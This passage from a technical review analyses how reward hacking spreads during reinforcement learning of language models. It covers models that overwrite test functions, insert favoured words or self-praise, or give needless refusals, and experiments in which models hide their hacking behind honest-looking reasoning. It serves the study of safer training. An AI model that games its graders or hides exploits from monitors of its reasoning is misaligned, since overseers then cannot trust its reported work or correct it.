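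The theory also assumes that rewards are 0 or 1 and that the grader is fixed and never rejects a correct answer. Its growth condition applies only to the model's current state, so a sum that is negative now can turn positive later.

### A retreat to honest solving, and a rebound

The most direct evidence that honest reward holds an exploit back comes from Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*. They adapted the overwrite environment and trained two small models that predate routine reinforcement learning in post-training, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On medium and hard problems, both models went through the same three phases in all five seeds:

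1. In roughly the first 10 steps, many rollouts rewrote the test function, but most of the rewrites failed. The models filled the function with assertions that their own solutions could not pass.
2. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly wrote ordinary solutions, few of them correct.
3. After about step 25, rewriting came back, this time with functions that simply printed a success message. It dominated the rest of training.

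By the end of training, Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9% of test problems when the loophole was available, and Llama hacked 78.9%. Without access to the test function, these models solved only 1.2% and 1.9% of problems, while versions trained without the loophole solved 15.2% and 6.8%.

The leakage term is one possible explanation for the retreat. A failed rewrite earned 0.5, the same as a failed honest attempt, so training discouraged it only in groups where some other answer earned more. In those groups, many of the rejected answers were rewrites, and training away from them also made the model less likely to rewrite in general. Wu and Tang suggest that honest practice in the second phase also taught the models what a passing answer looks like, which made the later hacks better. A simpler possibility is that a few rewrites without assertions worked all along and took 25 steps to build up. The published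 curves aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Either way, a run that looks clean at step 20 after early failed hacking may not have unlearned the hack.

They then swapped the hard problems for easy ones. Phi-4-mini kept solving honestly and never rebounded, while Llama, which solved fewer problems, still rebounded. Next they capped the number of correct rollouts that could contribute to each update, lowering the cap from 50 to 40, 30, 20 and 10. For both models, lower caps shortened the honest phase and made the rebound come earlier.

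The cap is the cleaner test, because making the problems easier changes many things besides how often honest solutions earn reward. It is also artificial, since it weakens the push toward honest solutions but not toward hacks. The result for easier problems agrees with Wong and colleagues' result on Qwen3-4B. None of the three models has more than about four billion parameters, and all the runs used some form of the same test-overwriting loophole.

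### Exploits that add to the task reward

Some exploits, such as a flattering phrase or a word the reward favours, can be added to a good answer to raise its reward slightly. An honest answer cannot match the exploit's reward in that case, because the highest-reward answer is both good and contains the exploit. Learning to do the task better can still slow the exploit's growth if differences in task quality account for most of the variation in reward.

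Prime Intellect varied the task in its runs with the hidden reward for "silver". Changing the number of visible checks, or the way they combined into a score, changed how fast the word spread:

| Visible task | Visible score during training | Steps until half of answers contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Pass every check or score nothing | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
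| Pass any one check | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all checks | 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven checks | 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The word spread fastest on tasks where the visible score could not change, either because the task was too hard for the model or because the model had already mastered it. If every answer in a group gets the same visible score, only the hidden reward for the word can produce a nonzero advantage. Prime Intellect describes this as competing gradients, because the visible and hidden rewards share the small amount of information each step carries about which answers were better.

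That account fits the extreme rows better than the middle ones. The visible score rose further with all the checks than with seven, so the word should have faced more competition, but it spread 19 steps sooner. Each row is a single run of a one-billion-parameter model. In a separate comparison, a run with no system message took 64 steps to reach the same point, so the gaps between the middle rows could be noise.

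A patch can make it easier for an exploit to spread. In a further run, Prime Intellect added a check that no word may contain the letter "v", so any answer with the hidden word, "silver", failed that check. The hidden word spread more readily than before. Many ordinary words contain a "v", so the check also lowered the visible score that an honest answer could reach. Once that score levelled off, using the hidden word was the only way left to improve.

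How quickly a model picks up such an exploit also depends on whether the exploit tends to appear in good answers or bad ones. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built an environment called CHERRL to study this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In rubric-based training, a language model judge scores each answer against written criteria. CHERRL uses two judges, one that gives a clean score and one that adds 0.5 whenever the answer has a particular feature (certain words, a blessing, a particular layout, or praise of itself). They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following prompts (VerInstruct) and medical questions (HealthBench), with one feature per run.

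They dated the onset of hacking to the first step at which the gap between the biased and clean scores and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature had both passed a threshold. They also computed an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. For example, if 20 of 100 good answers praise themselves (odds of 20/80, or 0.25) and 32 of 100 poor ones do (odds of 32/68, or 0.47), the odds ratio is 0.25/0.47, or 0.53. The ratio is above 1 when the feature is more common in good answers and below 1 when it is more common in poor ones.

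| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| VerInstruct | certain words | 1.09 | 116 |

Features that seldom appeared in good answers took hold last. According to the researchers, a feature common in good answers gets reinforced along with them, while a feature common in poor answers has its bonus partly offset by their lower task quality. The pattern persisted when they changed the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0, although a larger bonus made the features take hold earlier.

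The comparison covers only six runs and does not hold the starting rate fixed, so some of the late features may have been late because they were rare. Wang and colleagues suspect that rarity also explains why no hacking emerged in the two further settings, blessings on VerInstruct and layout on HealthBench. They used one model and built the biases into the judge themselves.

The late exploits were the most damaging. On a strict instruction-following benchmark, the model trained with the clean judge scored 33.3, the models that learned the favoured words or layout scored 27.3, and the model that learned self-praise scored 23.7. On HealthBench, the clean-judge model scored 47.4 and the self-praise model scored 36.1, again the lowest. A 200-step pilot would have shown the favoured words and the blessings, but not the self-praise in either run.

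### Choosing prompts and constraints

Before the run, a team can estimate how often the policy solves each prompt honestly, using the same samples it uses to estimate the exploit's starting rate. This requires a strict grader, because the training grader would count exploits as solutions. If no answers to a prompt pass the strict grader, the true solve rate could still be as high as about 17% with 16 answers, or about 5% with 64.

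Removing the prompts that the model cannot solve slows the exploit but does not stop it. Suppose that the model never solves 40% of the prompts and solves the other 60% about half the time. In a group with one exploit, the exploit's advantage is 2.81 on the first kind and about 1.31 on the second. If the exploit is equally common on both, the unsolvable prompts supply about 59% of the total push toward the exploit. Replacing them with prompts of the second kind cuts the push per step by about 31%. It also removes the problems that the model could learn the most from.

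Re-grading keeps those problems in the run. If the model solves a prompt 20% of the time and exploits it 0.09% of the time, about one accepted answer in 220 is an exploit. If it solves the prompt only 0.01% of the time and exploits it at the same rate, nine in ten accepted answers are exploits. A team that can run its strict grader on only some of the answers should therefore start with accepted answers to the hardest prompts.

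How hard the remaining prompts should be depends on the kind of exploit. If the exploit replaces the task and earns no more than a correct solution, easy prompts are safe in themselves, because an exploit has no advantage in a group where every answer passes. If the exploit adds to the task reward, easy prompts are as risky as ones the model can't solve, and the task should leave room for visible improvement throughout the run. No experiment has found a safe solve rate. A rate of about half was enough for four of Wong and colleagues' ten runs, and the same easier problems that kept Phi-4-mini from exploiting were too hard for Llama. The team has to measure the solve rate on the model it will train.

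A new constraint, such as an extra test or a ban on some construction, needs the same check before it goes into the reward. If it lowers the strict solve rate from 30% to 5%, the share of groups of 16 with at least one honest solution falls from 99.7% to 56%. In the other 44%, an exploit that gets past the constraint has no honest solution to compete with. A few hundred samples with and without the constraint are enough to detect a drop that large.

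## Choosing how advantages are computed

The worked examples so far mostly took a rollout's advantage to be its reward minus the group's average. Trainers differ in what they do next, which changes how strongly a lone exploit pushes on the model. GRPO divides the reward's difference from the average by the group's standard deviation, σ. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") doesn't divide by σ, and it also stops dividing each rollout's contribution by its length. DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization) divides by σ but changes the clipping and adds *dynamic sampling*, which discards silent groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full.

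Take a group of 16 in which passing the grader earns 1 and failing earns 0. Each passing rollout then has this advantage:

| Passing rollouts | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | DAPO's dynamic sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | group discarded |
| 1 | +3.87 | +0.94 | +3.87 |
| 8 | +1.00 | +0.50 | +1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | +0.06 | +0.26 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | group discarded |

The second row matters most for a rare exploit. If one rollout out of G earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the mean is 1/G and the standard deviation is √(G − 1)/G. The winner lies 1 − 1/G above the mean, so dividing by the standard deviation gives it an advantage of √(G − 1). For k winners, *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) gives an advantage of √((G − k)/k) for each winner and −√(k/(G − k)) for each loser.

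| Group size | Lone winner, undivided | Lone winner, divided | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.88 | 2.65 | 3.0 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 3.87 | 4.1 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 7.94 | 8.1 |

With one winner in 16, the GRPO update is therefore about four times the undivided one. (Some trainers compute σ with G − 1 in place of G, which gives the 3.75 of the earlier overwrite example.)

The ratio of four holds only when passing is worth one point more than failing. The undivided advantage grows in proportion to this gap, while the advantage divided by the standard deviation doesn't depend on it. In the overwrite environment the gap is three points, so a lone exploit has an undivided advantage of 2.81, and division raises it by only a third. With a gap of six points and groups of eight, division would halve the lone exploit's advantage.

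Division also caps the advantage at what the only successful rollout in a group would get, so an exploit with a reward of 100 affects the policy no more than one with a reward of 3.5. Penalties are capped too. Li and colleagues show that if a check catches one hack in a group of 16 and gives it an enormous negative reward, its advantage levels off at −3.75, and every other rollout gets about +0.25, including any hacks the check missed.

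### From one group to takeover time

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, turn the table into a formula for the whole update. Suppose k of G rollouts earn 1 and the rest earn 0. Let s₊ be the average score of the winners and s₋ that of the losers. The updates are:

- GRPO: σ × (s₊ − s₋)
- Dr. GRPO: σ² × (s₊ − s₋)

where σ = √(k(G − k))/G. The GRPO line follows in two steps. Each winner has the advantage (G − k)/(Gσ), so the k winners together contribute k(G − k)/(Gσ), and averaging over the G rollouts divides that by G. The result is k(G − k)/(G²σ), which is σ²/σ, or σ. The losers contribute the same amount with the opposite sign. Bay and Yearick call this the *group-standard-deviation identity*. It holds exactly for rewards of 0 and 1, before clipping and any KL penalty.

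In very large groups, the fraction of successful samples approaches the success rate p, so σ approaches √(p(1 − p)). The GRPO update then scales with √(p(1 − p)), while the Dr. GRPO update, which isn't divided by σ, scales with p(1 − p). At p = 0.09%, these factors are about 0.03 for GRPO and 0.0009 for Dr. GRPO. Equivalently, Dr. GRPO does gradient ascent on p, and GRPO does gradient ascent on 2 arcsin √p, which is steepest near p = 0 and p = 1.

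The one-logit model of the plain growth equations turns this into a takeover time. Its logit now climbs at √(p(1 − p)), and the time from p0 to 50% comes out as

T = 2(1 − 2p0)/√(p0(1 − p0))

A rare exploit now takes a time of about 2/√p0 to spread, where p0 is its starting probability, compared with 1/p0 under the plain gradient. An exploit that starts out a quarter as likely therefore takes twice as long to spread, instead of four times as long.

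Real groups are far too small for this when p0 is 0.09%. Half of all groups of 16 contain a winner only once the exploit reaches about 4% of rollouts, and at 0.09% the groups would need about 770 rollouts. Below that level nearly every successful group has exactly one winner. Such a group comes up with probability of about G × p and contributes √(G − 1)/G, so the average push is about p√(G − 1). That is still proportional to p. Division has multiplied the speed by a constant, and takeover time still scales with 1/p0. Adding up the exact average push from 0.09% to 50% gives these times, in the units of the earlier plain-gradient column:

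| Group size | Undivided | Divided |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,285 | 429 |
| 16 | 1,199 | 297 |
| 64 | 1,142 | 156 |
| Very large | 1,124 | 67 |

In groups of 16, division shortens the wait about fourfold, not seventeenfold as in the last row. Most of the 297 units pass while the exploit is still rare. If the exploit started at 1%, the wait with division would be about 33 units, so cutting the starting rate to an eleventh makes the wait about nine times as long. Under the square-root law, it would be only 3.4 times as long.

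These times assume plain gradient steps, one prompt, and a reward gap of one point. They are measured in updates, and larger groups need more rollouts per update, so a fixed budget allows fewer updates.

### The same boost for rare honest solutions

A lone correct solution to a hard problem gets the same advantage of +3.87 as a lone exploit, so removing the division by the standard deviation to slow an exploit also slows the learning of honest solutions on the hardest prompts.

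Bay and Yearick simulated this with 6,000 prompts, each with its own logit, training them for 150 steps in groups of eight. They took the starting success rates from Big-Math, a collection of about 216,000 mathematics problems with measured solve rates for Llama-3.1-8B. Among the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start, the average solve rate reached 99% with GRPO and 88% with Dr. GRPO. The simulation included no exploit, and the prompts shared no parameters.

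The Dr. GRPO paper treats the extra weight on hard prompts as a fault and calls it *question-level difficulty bias*. Relative to Dr. GRPO, GRPO weights an extra point of success rate by 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's success rate on the prompt. This weight is 2 for a prompt the model solves half the time and about 4.6 for one it solves 5% or 95% of the time. On the Big-Math solve rates, in the limit of large groups, problems solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time receive 13.9% of the total push without division by the standard deviation and 24.7% with it. In the simulation with groups of eight, their share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%, because extreme prompts often produce silent groups, in which every response gets the same reward.

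This bias matters for exploits because it shifts weight toward prompts where an exploit has the least competition from correct answers. Suppose one group of 16 responses, to a prompt the model cannot solve, contains a single exploit and 15 failures. Another group of 16, to an easier prompt, contains eight correct answers, one exploit and seven failures. Without division by the standard deviation, the eight correct answers have a combined advantage of 3.5, which is 3.7 times the lone exploit's 0.94. With division, they have 7.1, which is only 1.8 times the lone exploit's 3.87.

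*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues for a bias in the opposite direction, considering only groups that are not silent. In such a group, a winner on a hard prompt raises the average that the trainer subtracts from its reward, so its advantage comes out too small. For a prompt with a success rate of 0.09%, a winner's true advantage before division by the standard deviation is 0.9991, and the lone winner in a group of 16 gets 0.94. The shortfall is trivial at that stage but large after division, when the winner gets 3.87 instead of the 33.3 it would get with the true success rate. This is the same gap between small and very large groups, shown for a single rollout.

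Their remedy keeps a running estimate of the model's ability and gives more weight to prompts that are hard relative to it. It improved GRPO and several variants on five mathematics benchmarks. Nobody seems to have tried it with a flawed grader, where it would presumably strengthen a lone exploit on a hard prompt too. (Another 2026 paper on bias, Gao, Shi and colleagues' *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, concerns rewards that depend on the other answers in the group, such as diversity bonuses, and does not apply to an ordinary test suite.)

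### What the runs show

In the puzzle-world study, division raised the number of successful groups needed for take-off by about half, whereas the theory predicts that division helps a rare behaviour to spread.

Adam, which the study used, may be part of the explanation because it cancels constant factors in the gradient. Dividing by the standard deviation is nearly a constant factor when almost every group with a success has only one. In groups of four, one of the two sizes in those runs, the standard deviation is 0.43 or 0.5 in every group with mixed rewards, so division multiplies the advantages by 2.3 or 2. Ding found something similar in a toy model of training on majority answers in groups of three, where every mixed group splits two to one. Collapse set in at 548 problems with GRPO and 536 with an estimator that doesn't divide.

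That would explain why division failed to help, but not why it hurt. Division may have hurt by amplifying noise. Most attempts in the puzzle world succeed, and the few failures often come from a key that jams by chance. Division also magnifies the advantages in these nearly unanimous groups, so a single unlucky attempt in a group of 256 gets an advantage of −16. The larger gradients would shrink Adam's steps in every direction, including the useful one. Both explanations are conjecture. The cleanest test would be to divide the advantage under a plain optimizer, but Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues list no such run. When they combined division with a strong KL penalty, the combination needed about as many successful groups as a recipe with neither, perhaps because larger advantages make the penalty relatively weaker.

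No published experiment appears to compare GRPO with Dr. GRPO on the same hackable environment while holding the rest of the recipe fixed. The nearest is by Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained versions of Qwen3-VL, a model that takes images and text, on a deliberately broken reward. One exact refusal sentence earned 5 points, other answers with "sorry" or "cannot" earned 1, and everything else earned −1, with a deduction for length. A larger model then judged how often the trained models' answers were hacks, such as needless refusals:

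| Method | 2 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, range over all sizes | 48–53% | 48–53% |
| RLOO, range over all sizes | 67–68% | 67–68% |
| DAPO | 67.2% | 45.5% |

RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts in the group and does not divide by the group's standard deviation. Bay and Yearick show that its advantages equal Dr. GRPO's multiplied by G/(G − 1), where G is the group size, a factor that a slightly different learning rate would offset. So in this comparison, the method without the division led to more hacking. At two billion parameters, it also reached a high reward fastest, and GRPO was the slowest.

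The size of the reward gap can explain this. In a group of eight where one answer scores 5 and the rest score −1, the winner's advantage is 6 under RLOO and 2.65 under GRPO. The researchers give a similar explanation, that normalization dilutes extreme rewards. With a gap of one point, GRPO would give the larger advantage, so we can infer little from the result about a pass-or-fail grader. The comparison is also confounded because the RLOO runs included the KL penalty in the reward and the GRPO runs did not. The paper's list of DAPO settings covers the loss and clipping range but does not mention dynamic sampling.

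Other evidence suggests that the choice affects when an exploit takes over more than whether it does. *Multi-Reward Hacking* calculates the average course of training for a policy with three options. One is worthless, one usually solves the task, and one reliably collects an easier side reward and earns slightly more on average. Starting from a 45% probability for the task option and 5% for the side-reward option, GRPO, Dr. GRPO and the exact policy gradient all first raised the probability of the task option, then moved nearly all of the probability to the side-reward option. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), a three-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to exploit a loophole under both RLOO and GRPO, though the experiments did not compare the speeds.

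A team therefore can't count on either method to protect against an exploit. If the reward gap is one point and the optimizer is close to plain gradient descent, division probably speeds up a rare exploit. With Adam, it is unknown whether division speeds it up or slows it down.

### Discarding silent groups

For rewards of 0 and 1, a group is silent with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. If the model never solves a prompt and exploits it 0.09% of the time, 98.6% of groups of 16 are silent. Real datasets contain many prompts that the model never solves and many that it always solves. From the Big-Math solve rates, Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of 8 are silent, compared with 32% of groups of 16 and 17% of groups of 64.

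Trainers usually average the update over the batch. A silent group adds nothing to the sum but still counts in the denominator, so it shrinks the step. Suppose a batch has 16 groups, of which 12 are silent, three contain some honest successes, and one contains a lone exploit. If the trainer averages over all 16, the exploit's group has a weight of 1/16. If it drops the silent groups and averages over the other four, the weight is 1/4. If the other 15 groups are all silent, dropping them raises the weight from 1/16 to 1, and a single lucky rollout sets the direction of a full-sized update.

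DAPO's dynamic sampling refills the batch, which avoids that extreme but samples more prompts per step. If a third of the groups are silent, the trainer has to draw one and a half times as many groups, so the expected number containing the exploit per step rises by the same factor. In the overwrite run, the estimate of 46 for 200 steps would become about 69. The number per rollout sampled doesn't change, and neither does the ratio of exploit groups to honest ones, because the filter removes only groups that would have contributed nothing. The exploit will therefore appear sooner with dynamic sampling if recipes are compared by steps, but may not if they are compared by rollouts.

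The refill could take many rollouts on a very hard dataset. If the model solved none of the prompts and exploited each 0.09% of the time, filling 16 places would take about 1,100 groups, or 18,000 rollouts, and every group in the batch would contain an exploit. A team can check for this before turning on dynamic sampling by running its pre-training sample through the filter and re-grading what remains with a strict grader.

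Late in a takeover, the filter also discards groups in which every rollout uses the exploit, so the policy would spend its updates on prompts where some rollouts still fail. This follows from the filter's rule, but no published run has tracked it.

A group whose answers all earn the same reward can still change the policy if the loss includes a KL penalty. With no reward signal, the update comes from the penalty alone. Fatemi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with GRPO on four olympiad problems that it never solved. The reward stayed at zero, and the model's answers quickly shrank to fewer than 80 tokens, probably because short answers incur a smaller penalty.

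Silent groups exist only because the baseline comes from the group itself. *SPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a separate small model to predict each prompt's success rate and uses that prediction as the baseline, so one rollout per prompt is enough. A single exploit on a prompt with a predicted success rate near zero would then have an advantage near 1, about the same as under Dr. GRPO. If every answer to a prompt used the exploit, the predicted success rate would rise toward 1 and the advantage would shrink to zero, so this baseline would not push a hacked policy back toward honest solutions.

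### Rewards with more than two values

When rewards are 0 or 1, dividing by the group's standard deviation has a limited effect. In groups of eight, any group with mixed rewards has a standard deviation between 0.33 and 0.5, so the scaling differs between groups by at most a factor of 1.51. That factor rises to about 2 for groups of 16 and about 4 for groups of 64. Graded rewards have no such limit, because a group's standard deviation can be tiny.

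The overwrite environment shows this on a small scale because it gives a reward of 0.5 for code that compiles. In a group where 15 rollouts compile but fail the tests and one doesn't compile, the broken rollout's advantage without division is −0.47, a sixth of the size of a lone exploit's 2.81. With division it is −3.87, the same size as the lone exploit's. Training then gives avoiding syntax errors as much weight as passing the tests, which might slow an exploit somewhat on prompts where broken code is common.

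Dividing by the group's standard deviation is more dangerous for exploits that add a little to a graded score. Suppose a judge gives 15 answers 0.70 and the sixteenth 0.71 because it contains a flattering phrase. The flattering answer's advantage is 0.009 before division and 3.87 after, the same as for the only correct solution in a group of failures. The effect is this large only when the other scores are almost exactly tied. If they have a standard deviation of 0.05 for other reasons, the extra 0.01 adds only about 0.2 to the advantage after division. However, ties are common when a visible task is too hard or already mastered, and Prime Intellect's hidden word spread fastest in those settings.

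Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, encountered the problem in a system that recommends films. In one version of the reward, each title earned the share of Reddit users replying to a request who had named it. If one generated list in a group contained a title named by one replier out of 40, and the other lists contained nothing that anyone had named, dividing by the spread of the group's rewards gave that list as much advantage as if all 40 had named the title. One run on a three-billion-parameter Llama model diverged after about 850 steps. A run with the same reward on a different model, with an added control on list length, trained normally, and the researchers treat the fortyfold magnification as a worst case.

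Returning to rewards of 0 and 1 avoided the problem. The policy also kept improving when advantages were divided by the standard deviation across the whole batch, which keeps them small in a nearly tied group if other groups vary widely. A third option is to add a constant to the group's σ before dividing. With a constant of 0.1, the flattering answer's advantage falls from 3.87 to 0.09, while a lone correct answer among failures still gets 2.7.

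A team can compare these rules on its own prompts before training, because they all act on the same graded rollouts. The comparison uses the sample collected to measure the starting rate, sorted into groups of the planned size and labelled by a strict grader. For each rule, the team calculates the share of the total positive advantage that goes to exploits. A rule that gives exploits 2% is a safer start than one that gives them 10%, although this figure describes only the first step and leaves out the optimizer's effect. If the sample contains too few exploits to compare, the team can insert a known exploit into one rollout per group and recalculate the shares.

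## Setting the KL penalty

The KL penalty is the only term in the usual training objective that discourages an exploit. The trainer maximizes the average reward minus β times the *KL divergence* from a reference model, normally a copy saved before training. The divergence is the average of ln(π(x)/π_ref(x)) over answers x sampled from the current model, where π(x) and π_ref(x) are the probabilities that the current model and the reference write x. It is measured in *nats*, so β is the reward subtracted for each nat of divergence.

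The developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo left out the KL penalty when training on rule-based rewards, which let the models move further from their starting points, while Kimi's developers kept it for stability (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

### Where the penalty lets the policy settle

For a single prompt, the objective is the sum over answers of π(x) × [r(x) − β ln(π(x)/π_ref(x))], where r(x) is the reward. Suppose the trainer shifts a sliver of probability from one answer to another. The objective improves if the bracket is larger for the answer that gains. At the best policy no such shift helps, so the bracket has the same value for every answer. Solving for π gives

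π(x) = π_ref(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the reference model, tilted toward reward. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, start from the same formula to train image generators.

Now take a prompt on which honest attempts always fail and earn 0, while the exploit earns 1. The formula multiplies the exploit's odds by exp(1/β):

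p/(1 − p) = p0/(1 − p0) × exp(1/β)

The overwrite starts at a rate of 0.09%, which gives odds of about 0.0009. At β = 0.2 the multiplier is 148, and the exploit settles at about 12% of answers. It reaches half of answers at β ≈ 0.14 and 95% at β = 0.1. At β = 0.02 the multiplier is about 5 × 10²¹, and practically every answer is an exploit.

The β at which the exploit reaches half is 1/ln((1 − p0)/p0), which changes slowly with the starting rate p0. It is 0.22 for an exploit that starts at 1%, 0.14 for the overwrite, which starts at 0.09%, and 0.07 for one that starts at one in a million. The last exploit is 900 times rarer than the overwrite, but its threshold is only about half as large because the penalty grows with the logarithm of the change in probability. Moving from almost never using the overwrite to always using it adds a KL of ln(1/p0), or about 7 nats. At β = 0.02, the penalty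 is 0.14 points of reward, for a gain of a full point.

The formula describes where training would end, and a run may stop long before that. In the model with one prompt and one logit θ, the penalty changes the average push on the logit from p(1 − p) to

p(1 − p) × [1 − β(θ − θ0)]

where θ0 is the starting logit. The drag is zero at the start, when the policy and the reference are identical, and grows with each unit of log-odds the exploit gains. The penalty is therefore weakest while the exploit is rare. Under the replicator law, the 0.09% exploit takes 8% longer to reach half at β = 0.02 and 72% longer at β = 0.1. Under the plain gradient, where nearly all of the wait comes at the start, the delays are about 2% and 13%.

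### What β means in the trainer's code

These thresholds assume a reward gap of one point and a trainer that follows the stated objective exactly. Real training runs depart from both assumptions, sometimes by a lot.

The formula depends on the reward gap divided by β. A successful overwrite earns three points more than a failed attempt, so without normalization the threshold for β is about 0.43 instead of 0.14. If the trainer divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, the threshold no longer depends on the reward scale. When half of a group exploits the grader, the normalized advantages of the two halves differ by 2, so the threshold is about 0.29.

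Answer length changes the effective strength of β when the code averages either the KL term or the reward term over tokens and sums the other. With a 500-token answer, averaging the KL term and summing the reward term makes β act 500 times weaker, and the reverse makes it 500 times stronger. A trainer that skips groups with no reward gradient also loses their KL gradient, which would have pulled the policy toward the reference.

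The largest departure is in how the code differentiates the penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that GRPO's usual implementation does not optimize the stated objective. The implementation adds an estimate of the divergence to the loss, and automatic differentiation misses the part of the gradient that comes from the penalty's effect on which answers the model samples. The remaining gradient still pulls each token toward the reference, but it is equivalent to minimizing the *forward* KL divergence, which averages over the reference's choices instead of the current model's.

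This matters a good deal for a rare exploit. In the one-logit model the forward version drags on the logit at a rate β(p − p0). The push p(1 − p) balances it when p is close to 1 − β, almost regardless of the starting rate. For an exploit that starts at 0.09%, with a one-point gap and no normalization, the two versions settle here:

| β | Stated objective | GRPO's usual code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 100% | 98% |
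| 0.1 | 95% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 12% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 1.1% | 60% |
| 1 | 0.24% | 3% |

With division by the standard deviation and large groups, the balance under GRPO's usual code moves to an exploit share of 1/(1 + β²), which is half of the answers even at β = 1. This calculation covers a single decision, and nobody appears to have tested it on a planted exploit. It suggests that a β chosen from the tilted formula would protect a GRPO run much less than expected.

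The alternative is to subtract the log-ratio ln(π(x)/π_ref(x)) from each answer's reward, which gives the correct gradient. In mathematics training with Qwen2.5-7B at β = 0.05, this version did 6% better than GRPO's version on similar problems and 19% better on college science questions, both in relative terms. *A Comedy of Estimators* also describes two combinations that harm training. Adding the plain log-ratio to the loss produces a gradient that averages to zero, so the penalty contributes only noise. Subtracting GRPO's estimate from the reward made training collapse.

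Some trainers periodically replace the reference model with the current policy, which also weakens the penalty. If each round trains to convergence, it multiplies the exploit's odds by exp(1/β) again, so i rounds end at the same policy as one round at β/i, as Ackermann and colleagues derive. At β = 1, the overwrite is 0.24% after one round, half after seven and 95% after ten. Zhu and colleagues warn that a reference that follows the policy too closely allows this kind of drift. They add a second penalty, tied to the original model, and vary its strength with the reward so that it is weak early in training and strong later.

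The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* describes how early work on language models raised or lowered β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target. A rare exploit can become common without using much of the divergence that such a target allows. Raising the overwrite from 0.09% to half of answers adds about 2.8 nats per answer. Over 500 tokens, that is less than 0.006 nats per token, which would be easy to miss on a chart.

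### A sweep over four values

The UK AI Security Institute has published the most direct test of β on grader exploits. Golechha and colleagues trained four models at β = 0, 0.005 and 0.02 with a system prompt that described the exploits, and each model learned to hack at two or more of these values. One Olmo-32B run learned the exploits and later lost them. A separate sweep on Olmo-32B added β = 0.1 and also varied the wording of the hints. Lower values led to faster hacking.

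The calculations above predict roughly this outcome. All four β values in the sweep are below the overwrite's thresholds of 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43, and the hints probably raised the starting rate, which raises the threshold further. The sweep therefore gives little evidence about a β of 0.5 or 1, but it does show that values this small give little protection. At 0.02, the penalty made up only 2% to 3% of the total loss. A strong penalty raised the take-off threshold in the puzzle-world runs, so larger values can still delay a rare behaviour.

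### When the reasoning stops mentioning the exploit

With β = 0.02, Olmo models hacked about as often as with no penalty, but to the researchers' surprise, the models' written reasoning more often described an honest attempt at the problem. A model would work through an algorithm and then submit code that fooled the tests. The researchers call this unfaithful reasoning.

In a June 2026 follow-up, the same group at UK AISI trained three more seeds of Olmo-32B and found the same difference between runs with and without the KL penalty. In Qwen2.5-32B, about 70% of the reasoning was unfaithful even without the penalty, and nearly all of it was unfaithful with the penalty.

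Their explanation is that the KL penalty acts as a hidden reward on the reasoning. Describing a plan to cheat is unlikely under the reference model, so it increases the penalty. If the model can carry out the exploit without describing it, the description doesn't increase the reward, and training removes it. To check whether models need the description, the group asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini to find known exploits without writing any reasoning. The models almost always succeeded.

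The tilted formula supports the same conclusion. Two answers with the same reward keep the probability ratio they had under the reference model. If most of the reference model's rare exploits come with ordinary-looking reasoning, as EleutherAI found for the early exploits in its fine-tuning runs, then most of the exploits after a penalized run will also come with ordinary-looking reasoning.

Applying the KL penalty only to the final answer, and not to the reasoning, roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning. Subtracting 0.5 from the reward when the reasoning was unfaithful made the reasoning faithful, even though passing the tests earned 4 points. UK AISI is unsure about this second change, since a model might learn to satisfy the judge of its reasoning instead of reasoning faithfully. However, models that hacked with faithful reasoning gave misaligned answers on unrelated tests about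 three times as often as models that hid the hacking.

All of these runs used the same three exploits, which work on every problem and are easy to memorize, and another language model judged whether the reasoning was faithful. But the result matters to any team that reads the reasoning to catch exploits, because a β too small to prevent an exploit may still be large enough to keep it out of the reasoning.

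### The cost to honest learning

The penalty charges for change of any kind, including learning to solve a hard problem. The tilted formula gives these long-run shares for answers that earn one point, on prompts where every other answer earns nothing:

| Rewarded answer | Share before training | β = 1 | β = 0.4 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 0.09% | 0.24% | 1.1% | 12% | 95% |
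| Honest solution, hard problem | 1% | 2.7% | 11% | 60% | 99.6% |
| Honest solution, easier problem | 20% | 40% | 75% | 97% | 100% |

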